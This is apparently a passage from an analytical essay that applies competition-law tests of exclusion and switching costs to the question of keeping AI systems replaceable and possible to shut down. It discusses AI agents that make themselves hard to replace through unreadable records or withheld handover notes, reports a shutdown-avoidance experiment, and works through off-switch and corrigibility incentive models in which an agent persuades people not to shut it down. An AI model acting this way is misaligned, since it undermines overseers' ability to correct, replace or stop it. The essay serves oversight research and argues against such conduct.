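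The connections easily pass the "no economic sense" test. They would also be safe under the Ninth Circuit's approach in the Tyco case, since they are a genuine improvement. The D.C. Circuit would let a court weigh the gain against the harm, but here the gain is larger. The equally efficient competitor test gives a less sensible result. An equally good replacement would need months to build its own connections, so the agent seems to exclude it, although most of that delay would come with any change of system.

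When an AI is hard to remove, much of the cost of switching is inherent. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that a company changing AI provider may have to test the new model, adapt core parts of its applications, rebuild engineering workflows and retrain staff. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes a version of this called software production lock-in, where an organisation fits its tools, tests and skills to particular AI models and then depends on those models to produce its software.

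Such costs may shrink. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI can do the work of migration and run the old and new systems side by side until the new one is stable. Lock-in that consisted only of that labour would disappear. This is probably too optimistic about staff who have to learn a new system, but if it is even partly right, engineered costs will make up a larger share of the switching costs that remain.

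The operator should still examine each connection separately. If 25 of them produce nearly all the extra speed, while the other five save a few seconds and account for one of the four months, the agent would have trouble justifying those five. The operator can find them by switching off one connection at a time and measuring how long orders take, which is much easier than asking a court to value a redesign.

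| Test | Unreadable records | Missing handover notes | Deep integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No economic sense | Passes, because of a small saving | Passes | Passes |
| American sequence | Fails, because a readable copy was cheap | Passes, unless the agent stopped an earlier practice | Passes, except perhaps for the five slow connections |
| European tests | Fails for the same reason | Passes if the Bronner test applies | Passes if nothing easier to remove would work as well |
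| Equally efficient competitor | Fails | Fails for the hours that notes would have saved | Fails, though most of the delay is inherent |
| Raising rivals' costs | Fails | Unclear, because the agent added no new obstacle | Passes, because the operator gains more than it loses |

### The tools that carry over best

The "no economic sense" test is most useful as a first check. If an agent uses computing time to convert readable records into a private notation that brings no benefit, it fails the test, and nobody has to weigh benefits against harms. But an agent that passes may still have done something wrong, as the lift company's €1,000 saving shows.

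It works better to require the party that made switching harder to justify doing so. The European Commission requires a dominant firm to support its defence with verifiable evidence, such as internal documents from the time of the decision. The EU's General Court did not believe one of AstraZeneca's justifications, partly because no internal document supported it. An AI agent can explain its choice of format at least as well as a firm can, or it can record its reasons when it makes the choice.

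A language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything in seconds, so a document that would help a firm's defence is weaker evidence when an AI agent produces it. The overseer should ask for a reason that makes a measurable prediction, such as "the notation cuts computing costs by €1,000 a year", because a general claim that it "improves efficiency" is hard to check.

The removability rulings show how to judge each design choice separately, as the D.C. Circuit did with Internet Explorer. An AI agent's actions need the same separate scrutiny because its good work can otherwise hide a harmful step. *Human Control* (2023) formally defines an agent that people can reliably shut down, and finds that even such an agent could manipulate them if its other actions did enough good to make up for it. An overseer who asks only whether the agent is useful overall would miss the manipulation.

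Duties set in advance deal best with the missing handover notes, which are not a violation under most of the other tests. If the insurer had told its agent to keep such notes, the insurer would only have to show that they were missing. A gatekeeper's duties under the Digital Markets Act work the same way. The drawback is that a fixed duty also applies to agents that would be easy to remove. An overseer can limit this by imposing the full set of duties only on agents that would take more than, say, a week to replace.

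Such duties need a rule against circumvention. *Agentic AI* (2026) finds that when outsiders successfully challenge a technical choice, companies with enough control tend to move that choice to a level the challenge does not reach. It also describes how Google redesigned Chrome's extension interface. Volunteer-maintained filter lists still existed, but Chrome could no longer run them in full. An agent ordered to keep readable records could similarly keep the index to those records in a private notation.

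American lawmakers have proposed a similar duty for developers. Gartner's *First Take* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, which would require major AI developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. An off switch does not lower the cost of a shutdown for the companies that use the system. Gartner advises those companies to make sure their business processes would survive if a vendor had to go offline.

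### Requirements for a deployed AI

A company that wants to keep an AI system replaceable could set these requirements before deploying it:

1. The system keeps its records in a documented format that other programs can read, and keeps the original history as well as any summaries. When Goyal and Ray tried to repair inherited notes without the history, they never restored 90% of the new model's normal performance in 48 attempts. With the history, they succeeded in 34 of 48 attempts in one direction of the switch.
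2. The system regularly writes handover notes from the full record, not from its last summary. Someone then checks whether another system or a new employee can do the work with them.
3. Before taking any step that would add more than a day to the time needed to replace it, the system records the expected benefit and any alternative that would be easier to reverse. The overseer has to approve the step.
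4. A person or a separate system estimates the cost of replacement. The deployed system may point out what the company would lose, but someone else checks the figures.
5. Staff practise working without the system, for example for one day every three months, and measure how long it takes to hand the work to a replacement.
6. The system may not use other means to bring about what these requirements are meant to prevent. The overseer judges this by the measured replacement time, not by whether the system followed each instruction literally.

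The practice days draw on *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which recommends setting up independent fallback systems, retaining human expertise and testing transition procedures. *Can’t we just unplug it?*, a forum post about what makes systems hard to shut down, also suggests planning in advance how to limit the damage if a shutdown becomes necessary.

A company that expects to replace its system every four years, and would save €20,000 each time because of these measures, could justify spending up to €5,000 a year on them. Most of them would be a waste for a shop with a simple chatbot on its website. A hospital or a power company has reason to spend far more, because it may need to remove a dangerous system quickly.

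Measuring replacement time also makes the burden of justification easier to apply. If a handover took three days in spring and takes ten in autumn, the agent or its maker has to identify what changed and show how it benefited the work. If they cannot, the overseer can have the change reversed without proving intent.

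## Where the comparison between a dominant firm and an AI breaks down

An overseer can object to a switching cost that somebody engineered, but an AI system can be just as hard to switch off when nobody has done anything wrong. Competition law leaves a supplier alone in that situation, because its customers stay for a good product and usually have no urgent reason to leave. An overseer may have an urgent reason to switch off an AI system, since it may be dangerous.

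### Dependence that nobody engineered

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule its operating theatres, and the schedules are worth €100,000 a year. When the hospital bought the system, its own planners could have produced schedules worth €70,000 a year. Two years later the planners have left or forgotten how to do the work, and training new ones would take a year.

| | Value with the system | Value without it | Cost of a year without it |
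|---|---|---|---|
| At purchase | €100,000 | €70,000 | €30,000 |
| Two years later | €100,000 | €0 | €100,000 |

The hospital now learns of a fault that has a 3% chance each year of causing €3 million of damage, an expected harm of €90,000. At purchase it would have switched the system off to avoid this. Two years later it leaves the system on, even though the system is no better, because going without it has become much more expensive and would now cost €100,000 for a year.

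Based on these figures, the hospital is right to leave the system on. But they may underestimate the harm, and much of it may fall on patients rather than the hospital's budget. The system would pass every exclusion test because it did its job well and hid nothing. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, what matters is whether people still know enough to take the work back.

The evidence that people lose skills this way is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that had tested it directly. Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found a potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after.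 The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain some of the fall.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of a similar tool. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after they lost it. The trial was small, so its results are also consistent with a real fall to about 23%. The AI had also made no significant difference to what these doctors found, so they may never have relied on it much. Neither study covers the harder case of doctors who trained with AI from the start.

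The best reply to this objection is that competition law does not always require fault. In a British market investigation, the authority can act on a feature of the market that harms competition without finding any firm at fault. An overseer could likewise measure how well the hospital would cope without the system and, if it would cope badly, rebuild its planning staff. The exclusion tests would still help to decide who should pay for the rebuilding.

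Researchers on corrigibility start from the overseer's position and demand more. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four conditions for a corrigible system:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
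4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates new systems.

The fourth condition goes furthest beyond competition law, which imposes no general duty on even a dominant firm to keep its customers able to leave. Soares and colleagues were thinking of systems that rewrite themselves, so applying the condition to a hospital's planners goes beyond the case they had in mind. But the condition makes no exception for abilities that people lose because the system is useful.

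A standard that sounds stricter misses the problem. *Human Control* sets several conditions for a system that people can reliably shut down. As *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises one of them, the system must ensure that people order a shutdown whenever continuing would have negative expected value. Two years after the purchase, continuing is worth €10,000 to the hospital, so this condition doesn't require a shutdown order. The condition depends only on the value of continuing at the time of the decision, when the alternative has already been damaged.

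### Switching off without a replacement

Competition law protects a customer's choice between suppliers, but an overseer may want no supplier at all. Suppose the hospital could switch to either of two rival schedulers within a day, because all three use open formats and keep good handover notes. A competition authority would be satisfied with this market. But if all three schedulers run on the same faulty model, the hospital still has no sound alternative to switch to.

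*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone on 12 June 2026 and finished restoring access on 1 July. A customer with a second supplier could keep working, but a second supplier would not have helped if the order had covered every leading model.

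Some newer rules protect customers who leave without switching to another provider. The US law on online subscriptions requires a simple way to stop the charges. The EU Data Act covers customers who move to their own servers, and the Digital Markets Act lets people uninstall an app without choosing another. An overseer should likewise be able to order an AI shut down without first naming a replacement. But these rules only remove obstacles to leaving. Someone who cancels Amazon Prime can buy from a shop instead, while a hospital that shuts down its AI scheduler still needs a way to schedule its patients.

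Safety law is more useful here than competition law. Perez points out that operators have to shut down a chemical plant in a set order, because cutting the power abruptly may cause the explosion or leak they wanted to prevent. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required AI developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez also lists six places where somebody could halt an AI agent, from the model itself to the power supply, but halting it at any of them would not recall a message or payment it had already sent.

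*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known mathematical model of shutdown, helps to explain how dependence affects an off switch. It describes a robot that works for a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and let the human decide. Suppose the robot believes its plan has a 70% chance of being worth €50 to the human and a 30% chance of costing the human €80.

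- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 80 = €11.
- Switching itself off is worth €0.
- Waiting is worth 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 0 = €35, because the human will stop a bad plan.

The robot waits and has no reason to disable its off switch. This result depends on the human choosing sensibly. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not give the child an off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assign switching off a value of zero and measure everything else against it. Suppose instead that being without the robot would cost the human €90. A human who learns that the robot's plan will lose €80 would still let it go ahead, because switching the robot off would lose more. Waiting for the human's decision is then worth only €11, the same as acting at once. The switch no longer protects the human from a harmful plan, even though it works and the robot has not interfered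 with it.

If being without the robot cost only €10, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 10 = €32. A robot that really worked for the human would therefore prefer to be cheap to remove. Competition law never requires a supplier to have that preference. A firm may hope that its customers find it very hard to leave, as long as it does not use unlawful means to make leaving hard.

### Whether an AI may protect its own position

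Firms are entitled to act in their own interest, and a company usually doesn't have to share a good product with its competitors. But if a scheduling agent recorded that it had avoided a readable file format because the format would help its successor, its managers would be right to worry, even if the file cost almost nothing to translate.

Unlike a dominant firm, an AI agent works for somebody else. It has no agreed entitlement to stay in place, so it cannot claim most firms' freedom to refuse to help a rival. Its maker can still compete for the customer's business by lowering the price or improving the product.

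One can answer this objection by comparing the AI with an employee instead of a firm. Employees may argue for keeping their jobs, but they may not hide files to make themselves harder to replace. On this view, the exclusion tests still apply to an AI, but without the allowances that courts make for a firm's own interests.

People who think that AI systems may have interests of their own could dispute even this. Anthropic considers it possible, though speculative, that they do, and interviews its models before retiring them. If models do have interests, one may deserve a hearing before anyone switches it off. That would not entitle it to secretly make itself hard to remove, because its overseers would bear the burden of a claim they had never had the chance to consider. Defending such secrecy as self-defense, on the grounds that shutdown gravely harms the model, would require much better evidence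 about AI welfare than anyone has, and the argument is weaker still if the developer keeps the model's weights and can bring it back.

An AI may also keep running to finish its task. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an experiment in which models learned of a coming shutdown while solving maths problems. Three of them avoided it in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These models are now old, and their confusion about the instructions makes the results poor evidence that they wanted to survive.

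Soares and colleagues would rather build a system with no incentive to resist shutdown than restrain one that has it, but they show why this is difficult. Suppose an agent gets 100 points if it continues and 60 if it obeys a shutdown order, and the order has a 50% chance of coming. Its expected score is 80. Giving up 5 points of work to persuade its programmers not to give the order would cut the chance of shutdown to 10% and raise its expected score to 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5, so it persuades them. Raising the reward for shutdown to 140 creates the opposite problem, because the agent now gains by provoking its programmers into switching it off.

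Setting both rewards at 100 removes both incentives and makes the agent indifferent. But an indifferent agent also has no reason to keep shutdown possible. *Human Control* points out that such an agent does not prepare for a shutdown order and may therefore build other agents that nobody can correct. Similarly, the insurance company's agent had no wish to stay but wrote no handover notes.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if it kept running will reliably try to prevent the button press. One assumption is that the agent does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad objects that a request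 to shut down is also information. An agent that cares about people's wishes would take the request as a warning, just as a dog that wants to eat something horrible may still drop it when told.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues responded to the problem by training agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In simple games where an agent could prolong its run to collect more coins, the trained agents chose the length nearly at random. Thorstad objects that such agents can give up much of the available reward. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields ten, such an agent averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary one collects ten.

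Nobody would ask a company to be indifferent to bankruptcy, because companies improve their products largely to survive. It makes more sense to ask this of an AI whose task is set by someone else. Even then, Thorstad has a point, because a scheduler that is indifferent to whether it will still be running tonight may start work it will never finish.

### Who answers for a model's behaviour

Competition law applies to companies, and it assumes that a company's conduct comes from people who work there. Perez gives the example of Volkswagen, whose managers and engineers programmed its cars to cheat in emissions tests. In the freight company's case, nobody decided that the scheduling agent should write code that no employee could follow. One company trained the model, another may have built the scheduling product around it, and the freight company let the agent change the code.

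A claim in Europe can succeed without proof of intent, because abuse is an objective concept there. The requirement of dominance is a bigger obstacle. A developer with 3% of the market is not dominant, even if one customer's business depends heavily on its agent. Laws on economic dependence might sometimes help that customer. If the freight company built the agent itself from a free model, it has no supplier to bring a claim against.

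Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system or substantially modifies it takes over the provider's legal duties. The original company must cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but mainly to help show that the system meets the rules. Perez warns that the duty to act can pass to a company that is less able to stop the system.

The most promising reply is to assign responsibility to whoever has control. A model can only request a change to a file format. Ordinary software carries out the request, using passwords and permissions that somebody granted. Whoever controls those permissions can block the change and should normally be responsible for it. Employers are already responsible for much of what their staff do at work, including things they never ordered. If the same behaviour appears at hundreds of customers, the developer is better placed to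 notice and correct it, so responsibility should shift to the developer.

Liability rules work only if somebody has the means to intervene. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, mostly nobody had clear legal authority to act in cases of fraud or biased scoring, while in cases involving physical or autonomous systems, mostly nobody had the technical capacity. Reported incidents are not a fair sample of everything AI does, but they suggest that better liability rules would do less for agents than for other systems until somebody builds the controls to stop them.

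The corrigibility papers are little help in assigning blame. An engineer can test whether a system accepts shutdown without knowing who trained it, but a customer whose lorries sat idle for a month also needs to know who should pay for the loss.

### Cases that outlast the product

In the American Microsoft case, the appeals court ruled more than six years after the conduct began. In the European case about Microsoft's server protocols, the gap was nearly nine years.

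Google Android took longer. The dates come from Digital Policy Alert and the Court of Justice of the European Union.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2015 | The Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 20 April 2016 | It sends Google its objections |
| 18 July 2018 | It fines Google |
| 14 September 2022 | The General Court upholds most of the decision |
| 2 July 2026 | The Court of Justice dismisses the final appeal |

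That is more than eleven years, about nine times as long as GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. The comparison somewhat overstates the delay, because an appeal to the Court of Justice does not normally suspend the ruling being appealed, so a firm may have to change its conduct well before the case ends. But even the first decision took over three years.

The obvious reply is to set duties in advance, and AI law has begun to do this. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar way to halt them in a safe state. Organisations that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Perez examined forty laws, policies and other instruments on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of them fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again.

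The AI Act gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two in some of the worst cases. California and New York require developers to report within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but even that is slow for an agent that can empty an account in a minute.

Governments can act faster than competition cases allow. The order against Anthropic took effect on the day the government issued it, but it also cut off millions of people it was not aimed at, and the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic argued that the weakness behind the order was narrow and already known. Competition cases are slow partly because firms get to make such arguments first. A company dealing with its own agent needs far less procedure because it can reverse a mistaken shutdown the same afternoon, provided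 it has kept shutdowns from causing much disruption.

The AI Act mostly leaves the organisation using a system to judge whether a risk is serious enough to trigger the duty to suspend, which weakens that duty. A hospital that cannot operate without its AI scheduler has a strong reason to decide that the risk is not serious enough. A regulator could reduce this problem by using a test that outsiders can check. For example, if a hospital failed two practice days without the system, the regulator could require it to rebuild its planning staff before giving the system more work.
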